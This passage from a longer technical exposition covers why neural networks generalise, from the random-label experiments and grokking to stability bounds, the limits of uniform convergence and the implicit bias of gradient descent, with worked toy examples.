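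The networks also fitted CIFAR-10 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise. The training loss began to fall sooner than with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks therefore learned whatever pattern remained in the labels and memorised the exceptions.

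Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than a typical image network has.

### What random labels rule out

Suppose a theory gives an upper limit on the generalisation gap that depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the training settings. The limit is then the same for real and random labels. With random labels on CIFAR-10 the gap is 90 percentage points, so the limit must be at least that large. The theory therefore cannot explain why the gap is much smaller with real labels.

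Because the network can fit random labels, its number of parameters or VC dimension alone cannot explain why it generalises. Nor can the Rademacher complexity of everything the network can represent, which measures how closely a class of functions can match random labels and is near its maximum here. Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained model's loss. This measure takes the worst case over all datasets, including those with random labels.

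The argument from smoothness fails the same test, because with random labels lines 1 to 3 still hold but line 4, that the trained model will do well on new inputs, is false. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reason networks generalise must differ from the reason they are easy to train.

The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the labels or on the particular solution that training finds. For example, a network may need larger weights to fit random labels than to fit real ones, and that difference could be part of an explanation.

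Zhang and colleagues also tested whether regularisation explains generalisation. Regularisation means additions to training that favour some solutions over others, such as weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the photographs. Without any regularisation, the ImageNet network's test accuracy fell by 18 percentage points to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. With regularisation, a network still fitted about 90% of the random ImageNet labels. One CIFAR-10 network failed to fit random labels with weight decay, but the others succeeded. Regularisation therefore helped considerably, but it wasn't necessary for generalisation and usually didn't prevent memorisation.

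### Good fits that generalise badly

If a network can fit any labels, some of its parameter settings must fit the real training set and fail on other inputs. One way to find such a setting is to train a network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs with correct labels and 10,000 other photographs with wrong labels. Once the network fits all 60,000, it classifies the original training set correctly and gets all of the other 10,000 wrong.

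That construction needs wrong labels in the final training set. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, showed that stochastic gradient descent can reach solutions that generalise poorly even when the final training set has only correct labels. They made several copies of each training photograph, blacked out some of the pixels at random, gave each copy a random label, and trained a network to fit these copies. Starting from the resulting weights, they then trained the network as usual on the correctly labelled photographs.

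The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a standard image network called ResNet18. In every case the training accuracy was at least 99.99%.

| Method on the correct labels | Random starting weights | Weights from fitting random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
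| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With the plain method, the starting weights made a difference of almost 29 percentage points, although both networks fitted the training set perfectly. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the difference was about 40 points. From the bad starting weights, plain training moved the network only 0.21 times the size of the final weights, compared with 0.95 times from a random start. The network changed just enough to fit the correct labels and kept much of the complicated function it had learned before.

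Liu and colleagues conclude that regularisation matters much more than theorists had thought. Zhang and colleagues played down its importance, but the two sets of results are compatible. The three additions raise accuracy by about 10 points from random starting weights, where the plain method already generalises fairly well, and by 39 points from bad starting weights. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, removes most of the damage by itself, although it adds no penalty to the loss. What causes this recovery is still unclear.

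These results show that two networks with the same architecture and a perfect fit to the same training set can generalise differently, depending on their starting weights and the details of the training method. They do not show that ordinary training is likely to produce a network that generalises poorly, because practitioners do not normally start from weights that fit random labels.

### Generalising long after fitting

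A single training run can also fit its training data long before it generalises. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave its name to this delay, seen earlier with modular addition. In the paper's most extreme example, a small transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of all possible equations. It got nearly all of its training equations right in under 1,000 steps but showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000. Its accuracy on the other equations approached 100% only after about a million steps.

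The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. For one operation on permutations, with 25–30% of the equations in the training set, removing a further 1% of the equations increased the typical time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, training accuracy and accuracy on new equations rose together. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorised the training equations but never generalised within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the equations.

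To find out what changes during the delay, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a transformer adds modulo 113 after it has generalised. It represents each number a as an angle, 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k called frequencies. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. The score for each possible answer c is a weighted sum of terms of the form

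cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998. The network used five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores highly at one of them usually scores lower at the others.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. They then used the same method on earlier versions of the network and found three phases:

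- For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the examples without using the five frequencies.
- From pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, it came to rely more and more on these frequencies, although its loss hardly changed on either the training pairs or the new ones.
- From pass 9,400 to pass 14,000, the memorised part faded and the loss on new pairs fell sharply.

The sudden improvement on new pairs followed a long, gradual change inside the network. The training error did not show this change, because memorising and adding by angles both gave the right answers on the training pairs.

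### The role of weight decay

Something other than the training error must have favoured the second solution, and the main candidate is weight decay. At each step it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the decay strength. Once the network fits the examples, the gradient of the training error is small, so weight decay has more influence on how the parameters change.

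The curve from the opening section, x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), is a simple example of this effect. Gradient descent alone leaves c at its starting value, but weight decay shrinks c towards 0, so the curve approaches a straight line. This improves predictions if the data came from that line and worsens them if the data came from the curve with c = 1. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, such a parameter would take about 4,600 steps to shrink to 1% of its starting value, which is the same order of magnitude as the delay in their experiment.

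Their networks did not generalise on modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and weaker decay made the delay longer. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain how weight decay could also drive the learning of new features. In the networks they analyse, multiplying all the weights by s multiplies the output by sᴰ, where D is a fixed number, so shrinking the weights also shrinks the output. Suppose the tangent kernel stays fixed for a while, and consider one component of the correct answers, of size y, that lies along a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue Λ. The training error pulls the output f towards y at the rate Λ(y − f), while weight decay pulls it towards 0 at the rate Dλf, with λ suitably scaled. The two balance when

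y − f = y · Dλ/(Λ + Dλ).

Some error therefore remains even after every training answer is on the correct side of the cut-off. If Dλ = 0.02, the remaining error is about 2% of the component when Λ = 1, but 50% when Λ = 0.02. The components that the current features represent worst have the largest remaining errors. These errors keep changing the kernel, and under the conditions of the theory they strengthen the features needed for the task.

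The theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), so halving the weight decay should double the delay. Pracher and colleagues tested this on 7,560 small networks learning addition modulo 23, with different step sizes and decay strengths, and the delays matched the prediction. With too little decay, the networks were still only memorising when training ended, and with too much they could not fit the examples. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise found that weight decay worked only in a middle range, though it had more influence than any other factor tested.

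The timing does not prove that feature learning causes the delay, because linear models with fixed features can show the same 1/(ηλ) pattern, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, had already found grokking in linear regression and other non-neural methods.

Weight decay is not always necessary either. Power and colleagues' million-step example did not use it. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, in networks whose weights grew throughout training. This contradicts the claim that grokking always consists of a move from large weights to small ones. Some tasks show no delay. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), networks learned the parity of a few input bits while fitting the examples, or even before.

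The rule for updating the weights can also affect whether a network generalises. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared several rules on modular addition. Networks trained by backpropagation with common optimisers generalised. Networks trained with sign-SGD, which uses only the sign of each slope, or with feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through fixed random weights, also fitted the training set, but their accuracy on new pairs was still near zero after 15,000 passes through the data. The paper's explanation is that updates that do not follow the gradient of the loss can maintain weights that have no effect on the training outputs, which prevents weight decay from removing them.

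Grokking is clearest on small artificial tasks with little data, and most practical networks improve on training and test examples at about the same time. But when grokking occurs, the same training accuracy can go with either chance or near-perfect performance on new inputs within a single run, so fitting the training data is distinct from generalising.

### Bounds for the solutions that training finds

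After the random-label experiments, many theorists turned to bounds that depend on the trained network. A bound might use the size of the final weights or their distance from the starting weights. If this quantity is small for networks trained on real labels, the bound could be small for them and large for networks that have memorised random labels.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that bounds on generalisation error can get worse as the amount of training data increases. They trained five-layer networks on n handwritten digits, with n ranging from 128 to 32,768, and updated the weights after each example. Test error fell roughly in proportion to n^(−0.43), but the weights' distance from their starting values and a measure of the size of the weight matrices both grew with n. As a result, two published bounds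 grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Over the whole range, test error fell to about a tenth of its value at n = 128, while the bounds grew more than fortyfold. The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that uniform convergence can fail completely, even for a linear classifier. In their example, each input consists of a few numbers that carry a signal and D numbers that are pure noise, where D is very large. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise averages zero and has a squared length of about 32. Training starts with all the weights at 0 and adds y times each input to them.

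After n examples, the signal weights are 2nu and the noise weights are the sum of all the training noise, with each term multiplied by its label. The classifier is correct if its output has the same sign as y. We can therefore multiply the output by y and check whether the result is positive:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
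| New example | 4 | close to 0 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The noise in a training example matches its own contribution to the weights, which accounts for the 32. The noise in a new example is unrelated to the weights, so its effect is small if D is much larger than n. If D = 10,000n, for instance, the effect is typically about 0.3 in size, far too small to outweigh the signal. The classifier therefore generalises almost perfectly, but it misclassifies every training example whose noise has been reversed.

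Reversed noise has exactly the same probability distribution as the original noise. If S is a random training set, the reversed set S′ is therefore just as typical a sample as S. This is enough to make the bound empty:

1. A uniform-convergence bound must hold on a collection of samples with a total probability of at least 1 − δ. If δ is at most 1/4, the probability that both S and S′ belong to this collection is at least 1/2.
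2. The bound covers every function that training produces from samples in the collection, so it covers the classifier trained on S.
3. It must hold for that classifier on the sample S′ too. The classifier's expected error is at most some small ε, but its error on S′ is 1. The bound must therefore be at least 1 − ε.

The problem arises because uniform convergence must cover every pairing of a function with a typical sample, including the pairing of the classifier with S′. In practice nobody would happen to test the classifier on S′, since constructing S′ requires knowing the training set. Using a smaller class of functions does not solve the problem, because the class already contains only functions that training finds, and all of them generalise well.

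Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a network with 100,000 hidden units. It learned to tell whether a point in 1,000 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and switched its label, the network got every moved point wrong. They conjecture that gradient descent finds functions that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities around the training points. These irregularities ruin a uniform-convergence bound but seldom affect new inputs.

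### How much the result rules out

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof has limits. It covers bounds on |R − R̂|, which limit the difference in both directions, but a guarantee of generalisation only has to rule out an expected error much higher than the training error. On the reversed set, the classifier's error is much higher than its expected error, so the argument might not apply to a truly one-sided bound. But Nagarajan and Kolter found it hard to make existing methods one-sided, and later attempts have had little practical success. The result also does not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

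We could also prove a bound for a simplified version of the model. If we set all the noise weights in the linear example to 0, the classifier still generalises well, and it has so few weights left that an ordinary bound works. Nagarajan and Kolter object that this explains only why the simplified classifier generalises. They prove that no uniform-convergence bound can explain why the original classifier does so in this example.

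In 2026 LawrenceC revived the discussion with a series of essays. The first, *Quick Paper Review*, responded to Simon and colleagues' claim that a scientific theory of deep learning is on its way. The next, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, argued that the random-label experiments had ended hope of explaining generalisation by the simplicity of what networks can learn. A further essay described Nagarajan and Kolter's result as the final blow to that approach. LawrenceC uses "deep learning theory" to mean the attempt to derive generalisation bounds from classical learning theory, which is narrower than the title suggests.

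Some readers disputed how much of the existing theory had been refuted. One commenter pointed out that theorists already knew in 2014 of bounds that treat some functions in a class more favourably than others. On that view, Zhang and colleagues showed only that theorists had not yet found the right measure of complexity. The objection is fair for the random-label experiments, which exclude only explanations that depend on neither the labels nor the solution found. But a better measure of complexity would still have to avoid the problem that Nagarajan and Kolter identified.

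In a comment on LawrenceC's essay, Dmitry Vaintrob replied that most theorists had already given up on the VC dimension for interesting data, so its failure did not count against newer theories. He said that the theory of infinitely wide networks with a fixed kernel can reproduce how networks generalise on handwritten digits, but not the method they learn for modular addition. According to Vaintrob, mean-field theory, which describes wide networks whose features change during training, reproduces that method as well.

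LawrenceC replied that the essay did not argue against theoretical research, but that a new theory should offer a clear new insight or interesting experimental results. A few days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, LawrenceC gave mean-field theory more credit, mainly because it had led to a practical method for choosing training settings for large networks. LawrenceC maintained that the two negative results still damage the older approach, and that mean-field theory mostly addresses different questions.

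## What the training procedure adds: stability and a preference among solutions

Uniform convergence has to hold for every function that training might choose. A different approach is to measure how much the trained model depends on any single example. If replacing one photograph out of 50,000 barely changes the network, it has not memorised that photograph, and its loss on that photograph should be close to its loss on one it has never seen.

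### Why stability gives a small gap

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied this idea to stochastic gradient descent. They call a training procedure ε-uniformly stable if replacing one example in any training set changes the trained model's loss on any given example by at most ε, on average over the random choices made in training.

To see why this limits the generalisation gap, let S be a random training set containing the example zᵢ, and let S′ be the same set with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example z′. The model trained on S was not trained on z′, so its average loss on z′ is the expected error. Since z′ and zᵢ come from the same source, the average loss on z′ of the model trained on S′ equals the average loss on zᵢ of the model trained on S, which is the training error. The two training sets differ in only one example, so the two models' losses on z′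 differ by at most ε on average. The average gap is therefore at most ε.

### Where smoothness helps

To show that stochastic gradient descent is stable, Hardt and colleagues assume that the loss on each example is convex in θ, that its gradient is never longer than L, and that the gradient changes at most β times as fast as θ does. The last assumption is the smoothness condition from the descent guarantee.

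Now run the algorithm on S and on S′, from the same starting point and with the examples in the same order. At most steps both runs use the same example. Let g and g′ be its gradients at the two current settings, θ and θ′. For a convex loss that satisfies the smoothness condition, (g − g′)·(θ − θ′) is at least ‖g − g′‖²/β. The squared distance between the runs after the step is therefore

‖θ − θ′‖² − 2η(g − g′)·(θ − θ′) + η²‖g − g′‖² ≤ ‖θ − θ′‖² − η(2/β − η)‖g − g′‖².

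If the loss is convex and β-smooth and the step size η is at most 2/β, a gradient step cannot increase the distance between two runs. The one-parameter loss ½aθ² shows why the proof needs both convexity and smoothness. Each step multiplies the distance by |1 − ηa|, which is at most 1 when a lies between 0 and 2/η. If a is negative, the loss is not convex and the runs move apart. If a is above 2/η, both runs overshoot the minimum and end up further apart.

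With probability 1/n, a step uses the one example that differs. Each run then moves by at most ηL, which adds at most 2ηL to the distance. The average growth per step is thus at most 2Lη/n. Adding this up over all the steps gives the distance between the final parameters, and multiplying by L converts it into a difference in loss:

gap ≤ (2L²/n) Σₜ ηₜ.

So smoothness in the parameters can contribute to generalisation, but only together with convexity and a limit on the total amount of training.

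With L = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, k passes through n examples take kn steps, and the bound is 0.02k. It is 0.02 after one pass and 2 after a hundred. Because n cancels out, more data lowers the bound only if the step size or the number of passes falls as n grows. With a step size of η = 1/√n, one pass through 50,000 examples gives a bound of 0.009.

The lookup table from the previous section satisfies all three assumptions, although training it on some strings doesn't improve its predictions on others. Suppose the strings are so long that a new one almost never appears in the training set, and that the loss is half the squared error. With η = 0.01, one pass lowers the training loss from 0.5 to 0.49. The gap between training and test loss is then 0.01, within the bound of 0.02, because the table has barely begun to fit the examples. After 25 passes the bound reaches 0.5, the largest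 gap possible here. The theorem still holds, but it no longer limits the gap, even though the training loss is still 0.30 and the table is far from fitting the examples.

Hardt and colleagues conclude that a model which fits its training data in few enough steps must generalise. The table can never fit its data that quickly, and their theorem does not address whether a network can.

### Training time, non-convex losses and labels

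The growth of the bound with training time is not just a weakness of the proof. Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, constructed smooth convex problems with a single parameter on which the expected error exceeds the best possible by at least a constant times

1/(ηT) + ηT/n

after T steps. The first term comes from stopping too early and the second from overfitting. The examples' gradients are random and do not cancel exactly in a finite sample, so the parameter drifts by about η/√n per step. The result is different if one parameter setting minimises the loss on every example at once. In that case Zhang, Teng and Zhang conjecture that long training does no harm, and they support this with analyses of one-parameter problems and linear regression.

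If the loss curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, the bound on the gap between the two runs no longer depends on training time. Each shared step brings the runs closer together, and for small enough constant steps the gap is at most 2L²/(γn). A penalty on large weights can add this curvature to a convex loss, but it also pulls the model away from an exact fit.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which Hardt and colleagues' guarantee is much weaker. A step on an example that both runs share can now multiply the distance between them by 1 + ηβ. The proof limits this growth by using step sizes that shrink as c/t. It also uses the fact that the runs stay identical until the differing example is first drawn, which usually takes many steps. For losses between 0 and 1, the resulting bound is proportional to T^(βc/(βc+1))/n. With β = 10, c = 0.1, L = 1 and 50,000 examples, the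 bound is only 0.018 after a million steps. But the step sizes add up to only about 1.4, the same total as 144 steps of size 0.01.

Practical training usually takes far larger steps. In the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained at the edge of stability, ηβ was at least about 2, so the proof would allow the distance to triple at each step and grow by a factor of about 59,000 in ten steps.

The bounds also ignore the labels, so the objection from the random-label experiments applies to them. Fitting random CIFAR-10 labels gave a gap of 90 percentage points but took at most 3.5 times as long as fitting the real ones. If such a bound on the share of wrong answers grows at most in proportion to training time, it must be at least 90/3.5, or about 26, points when the network has fitted the real labels. The ResNet18 trained by the plain method in the previous section had a gap of about 15 points.

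### Bounds that depend on the data

Newer stability bounds replace the worst case with quantities measured during training. Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, studied deep networks with smooth units that sort inputs into two classes. For full-batch gradient descent, they proved that the average gap is at most

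(2.2/n) E[Σₜ R̂(θₜ)],

where the sum adds up the training loss before each step. Labels that the network fits quickly give a small sum. If the loss averages 0.05 over 10,000 steps on 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.022. If the labels are random and the loss averages 0.6 over the same number of steps, the bound is 0.26.

This is an improvement, but the theorem requires very wide networks. It assumes that some setting of the weights with low training loss lies within a distance ρ of the starting weights, and the width must be at least a constant times (6ρ)^(6D+4), where D is the number of hidden layers. For two hidden layers and ρ = 1, (6ρ)^(6D+4) is about 2.8 trillion, before multiplying by the constant. Training also stays near the starting weights, as in the lazy regime.

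Taheri and colleagues then assume that the network's starting tangent features, the slopes of its output with respect to each parameter, separate the two classes by a margin γ. Under this assumption, the expected loss falls in proportion to 1/(γ²n), with a factor that grows exponentially with depth. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, reduced this factor to the sixth power of the depth and covered ReLU networks. Existing stability proofs need smooth units, so they instead bounded the complexity of the networks that training can reach near its start. Both papers assume that the architecture's starting features already suit the data well enough to provide the margin that gradient descent uses.

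Work from 2026 extends these methods but keeps similar conditions. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) requires a width that grows with the fourth power of ηT, and ηT can be at most about n divided by a logarithm. *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* (2026) averages over training sets, so its bounds reflect the curvature of the loss and the noise in the gradients. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends the theory for convex losses to include momentum.

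### Convex problems on which gradient descent overfits

Theorists have tested how much of this depends on smoothness, using problems where the loss is convex with a bounded slope and the parameters are confined to a ball of radius 1. These problems have no poor local minima, but some settings that fit the training data still generalise badly. Suppose each example is a list of d random bits z₁ to z_d, and the loss is Σₖ zₖθₖ². The best setting is θ = 0. With ten training examples and 10,000 bits, there are typically about ten positions where every training example has a 0. Setting one of those parameters to 1 leaves the training loss at 0 but raises the expected loss to 1/2.

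Gradient descent that starts at θ = 0 would never reach this bad fit on its own. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, made it do so by adding terms with kinks. At a kink, an arbitrarily small shift in θ can completely change the direction of the gradient, so even a very slight dependence of the parameters on the training set can determine all the later steps. If each of T steps moves a different parameter by η, the total distance is η√T. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* had already shown that runs on nearly identical datasets can end up this far apart when the loss is not smooth.

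In Amir and colleagues' construction, full-batch gradient descent with T steps of size η has an excess expected error at least of order η√T + 1/(ηT). With n training examples and n steps of size 1/√n, this error does not shrink as n grows. Stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once reaches an excess error of order 1/√n in the same number of steps. To get within ε of the best possible error, full-batch gradient descent needs about 1/ε⁴ steps and the stochastic version about 1/ε². For ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 steps compared with 100, ignoring constants. A penalty on large weights did not remove the difference.

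That construction needs more than 2ⁿ parameters, but later work found similar failures in problems of more realistic size. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024) reduced the number to about n². In its problem, the first gradient step records the whole training set in one block of parameters. Later gradients depend on this record and lead to parameter values that fit these examples but fail on others. *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) needed only a number of parameters proportional to n, and showed that gradient descent with common settings can do as badly as the worst possible fit.

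Stochastic gradient descent can have the same problem once it has seen all the data. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) gives an example in which the step size that is optimal for one pass leads to a large expected error after a second pass.

In all these problems some fits generalise, but gradient descent ends up at one that doesn't. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) constructs a problem with n training examples and 6n parameters. With probability at least 1/2, every setting whose training loss is within about n^(−3/2) of the minimum has a large expected error. Another setting generalises, but its training loss is above the minimum, by at most about n^(−1/2). For 10,000 examples these gaps are 0.000001 and 0.01, ignoring constants. Any algorithm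 that fits the examples too closely fails on this problem, whatever its preference among close fits.

| Construction | Is the loss smooth? | Number of parameters | What overfits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and colleagues | No | more than 2ⁿ | gradient descent |
| Schliserman and colleagues | Differentiable, but the gradient can change extremely fast | about n² | gradient descent |
| Livni | No | proportional to n | gradient descent |
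| Vansover-Hager and colleagues | No | proportional to n | stochastic gradient descent, by the end of the second pass |
| Burla and Livni | No | 6n | every close fit |
| Zhang, Teng and Zhang | Yes | 1 | both versions, if training is long |

Schliserman and colleagues' loss bears most directly on the argument, because it is convex and differentiable everywhere, yet gradient descent still fits the sample and fails on new data. Differentiability is therefore not enough for generalisation, even in a convex problem. A usable limit on β does rule out this kind of failure when training is short, by Hardt and colleagues' theorem. Burla and Livni state that their lower bounds do not cover smooth losses. Vansover-Hager and colleagues object that the only smooth construction in the table lets the loss grow without limit, which makes learning hopeless for any method.

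All of these problems were designed to make an algorithm fail, and none resembles a photograph classifier. They disprove general claims about gradient descent but do not show what it will do on ordinary data.

### Which fit gradient descent finds

The other argument for the training procedure is that, when many settings fit the examples, gradient descent tends to find a particular one. This preference is an implicit bias, because nothing in the loss specifies it. For linear regression we can work it out exactly.

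The model is f(x; θ) = θ·x and the loss is the squared error. The gradient on example i is 2(θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, a multiple of the input xᵢ. Every step therefore adds some combination of the training inputs to θ, and so does the whole run. Let θ₀ be the start, θ* the fit that training reaches, and θ′ any other exact fit. Both fits give the same output on every training input, so θ′ − θ* is perpendicular to all the training inputs, and hence also to θ* − θ₀. By Pythagoras's theorem,

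‖θ′ − θ₀‖² = ‖θ′ − θ*‖² + ‖θ* − θ₀‖².

No exact fit is closer to the start than θ*. If training starts at zero, θ* is the fit with the smallest norm.

Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 2) with the answer 5. Every θ on the line θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5 fits it. Gradient descent can only move θ in the direction (1, 2), and where it meets the line depends on where it began:

| Start | Final θ | Norm of the final θ | Output on (1, 2) | Output on (1, 0) |
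|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 5 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 5 | 3 |

Both rows use the same model, loss, algorithm and data. Both starting points also give an output of 0 on the training input, so the training error falls identically. Yet the predictions for (1, 0) are 1 and 3, and nothing in the training run shows which is right. If the answers come from θ = (3, 1), the smallest-norm fit is wrong.

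Starting with weights near zero is a sensible default when small weights are plausible, but judging them plausible is an assumption about the problem. In the lookup table, the smallest-norm fit gives 0 for every unseen string.

### Classification and the widest margin

Classifiers usually train on a loss that never reaches zero, so their weights can keep growing after every training example is classified correctly. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−yθ·x)), the direction of θ still converges. Zhang, Teng and Zhang cite several studies showing that gradient descent finds the maximum-margin solution, the boundary farthest from its nearest training example.

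A small example shows why. Let the training inputs be (1, 0), with label +1, and (0, −2), with label −1. Once they are well classified, their losses are close to e^(−θ₁) and e^(−2θ₂). If we use these simpler losses throughout and let θ change continuously from a start at zero, then after time t

θ₁ = ln(1 + t) and θ₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t).

The ratio of θ₁ to θ₂ approaches 2, and when θ points in the direction (2, 1), the boundary is equally far from both inputs. In general, the examples closest to the boundary have the largest remaining losses, so they contribute most of the gradient, and training moves the boundary away from them.

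The starting point still matters for a long time, because the weights grow only logarithmically. At t = 1,000,000, θ is about (13.8, 7.6), while a run that starts at (0, 10) has reached about (13.8, 10.0). Both classify the training inputs correctly, but they classify the new input (1, −1.6) differently, with scores of 1.7 and −2.2 respectively. The second run's classification of this input changes only after nearly ten times as much training.

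### What changes in deep networks

In a network, the preference also depends on how the parameters produce the function. In the regression example, we can write the two weights as squares, θ₁ = u₁² and θ₂ = u₂², and train u₁ and u₂ instead. Each θ then changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so a weight grows faster as it gets larger. If both θs start at 0.01, training ends at about (0.16, 2.42), whereas the ordinary linear model ends at about (1.00, 2.00) from the same start. For the input (1, 0), the squared version predicts 0.16 and the linear model predicts 1.00. Training the squared version favours solutions that rely on few inputs, even though the loss and the algorithm are the same.

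No comparably simple rule covers deep networks in general. Zhang, Teng and Zhang say the implicit bias of non-linear models, and of other losses, is still hard to characterise. The clearest results apply near the start of training. Taheri and colleagues show that, under their width condition, the network's parameters end up no further from their initial values than a constant times the distance to the nearest low-loss setting. This is a looser version of the closest-fit rule for linear regression.

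Ordinary networks similarly depend on where training starts. Liu and colleagues started from weights that had first fitted random labels, and staying close to those weights did harm, so the value of a preference for nearby solutions depends on the starting point. Details of the algorithm, such as batch size, also matter. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026), a small study on standard image datasets, reports a difference of 1.61 percentage points between small and large batches. The next section discusses whether such effects work through "flat" solutions.

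### Coherent gradients

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, try to explain both stability and the choice of solution by comparing the gradients of different examples. A full gradient step averages these gradients. When many of them move a parameter in the same direction, their contributions add up and the parameter changes quickly. A change that would help only one example is divided by the number of examples. Gradient descent therefore learns shared patterns first, and removing one example has little effect on what it learns from them. If there are no shared patterns, it has to memorise the examples one at a time.

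Their illustration is a linear model with six weights, trained from zero on four examples and tested on a fifth. In the "real" dataset, each example has one feature of its own and one that all five share. Both features equal the example's answer, which is +1 or −1, and the example's other features are 0. The "random" dataset is the same without the shared feature. At the first step on the real data, the gradient for the shared weight is four times as large as for any other. Training ends with a shared weight of 0.8 and a weight of 0.2 on each training example's own feature, so the output on the fifth example is −0.8 (the correct answer is −1). On the random data, the weight on each training example's own feature becomes 1, and the output on the fifth example is 0. This second solution would also fit the four real training examples perfectly, but gradient descent from zero does not reach it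 on the real data.

With m training examples instead of four, the shared weight becomes m/(m + 1). Removing one of a thousand examples would then reduce the size of the output on that example from 1 to 0.999, whereas in the random dataset it would fall to 0.

Chatterjee and Zielinski measured how well the gradients of different examples agree in several common image networks, and found very different values for real and random datasets. If the coherence explanation is right, suppressing weight changes that come from only a few examples should reduce memorisation. To test this, they replaced the plain average of the gradients with averages that are less sensitive to individual examples, and report that this reduced memorisation and improved generalisation. The toy model shows the effect in an extreme form. If each weight follows the median of the four gradients, only the shared weight changes.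 The output on the fifth real example becomes exactly −1, and the model learns nothing from the random data.

This intervention is better evidence than a correlation between coherence and test error would be. It does not explain why the gradients agree in the first place, though. The inner product of two examples' gradients is

ℓ′ᵢ ℓ′ⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where ℓ′ᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on example i, and K is the tangent kernel. The slopes depend on the labels, and K depends on the architecture, the inputs and the current parameters. Chatterjee and Zielinski accept that no guarantee of stability can hold for every dataset. They also point out that decision trees, which learn by repeatedly splitting the data into groups, can likewise memorise random data and generalise on real data.

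Both factors are easy to change in the toy model. If we reverse the labels of two of the four real training examples, K stays the same, but two examples now push the shared weight up and two push it down. The weight stays at 0, and the model memorises. If we instead keep the original labels but shrink the shared feature to a tenth of its size, the feature still determines every answer, and all four examples still push its weight in the same direction. But gradient descent now fits the examples mostly through their own features, and the output on the fifth example is −0.04 instead of −0.8.

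## Whether networks generalise when gradient descent is removed

If networks generalise mainly because of how gradient descent chooses among solutions, then networks found in some other way should generalise much worse. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam et al., 2020) trained an image network with 11 gradient methods and 2 gradient-free methods, and all 13 trained networks generalised far better than a linear model. Swapping optimisers is only a weak test, though, because these methods all search for a lower loss and so could favour the same kinds of solution.

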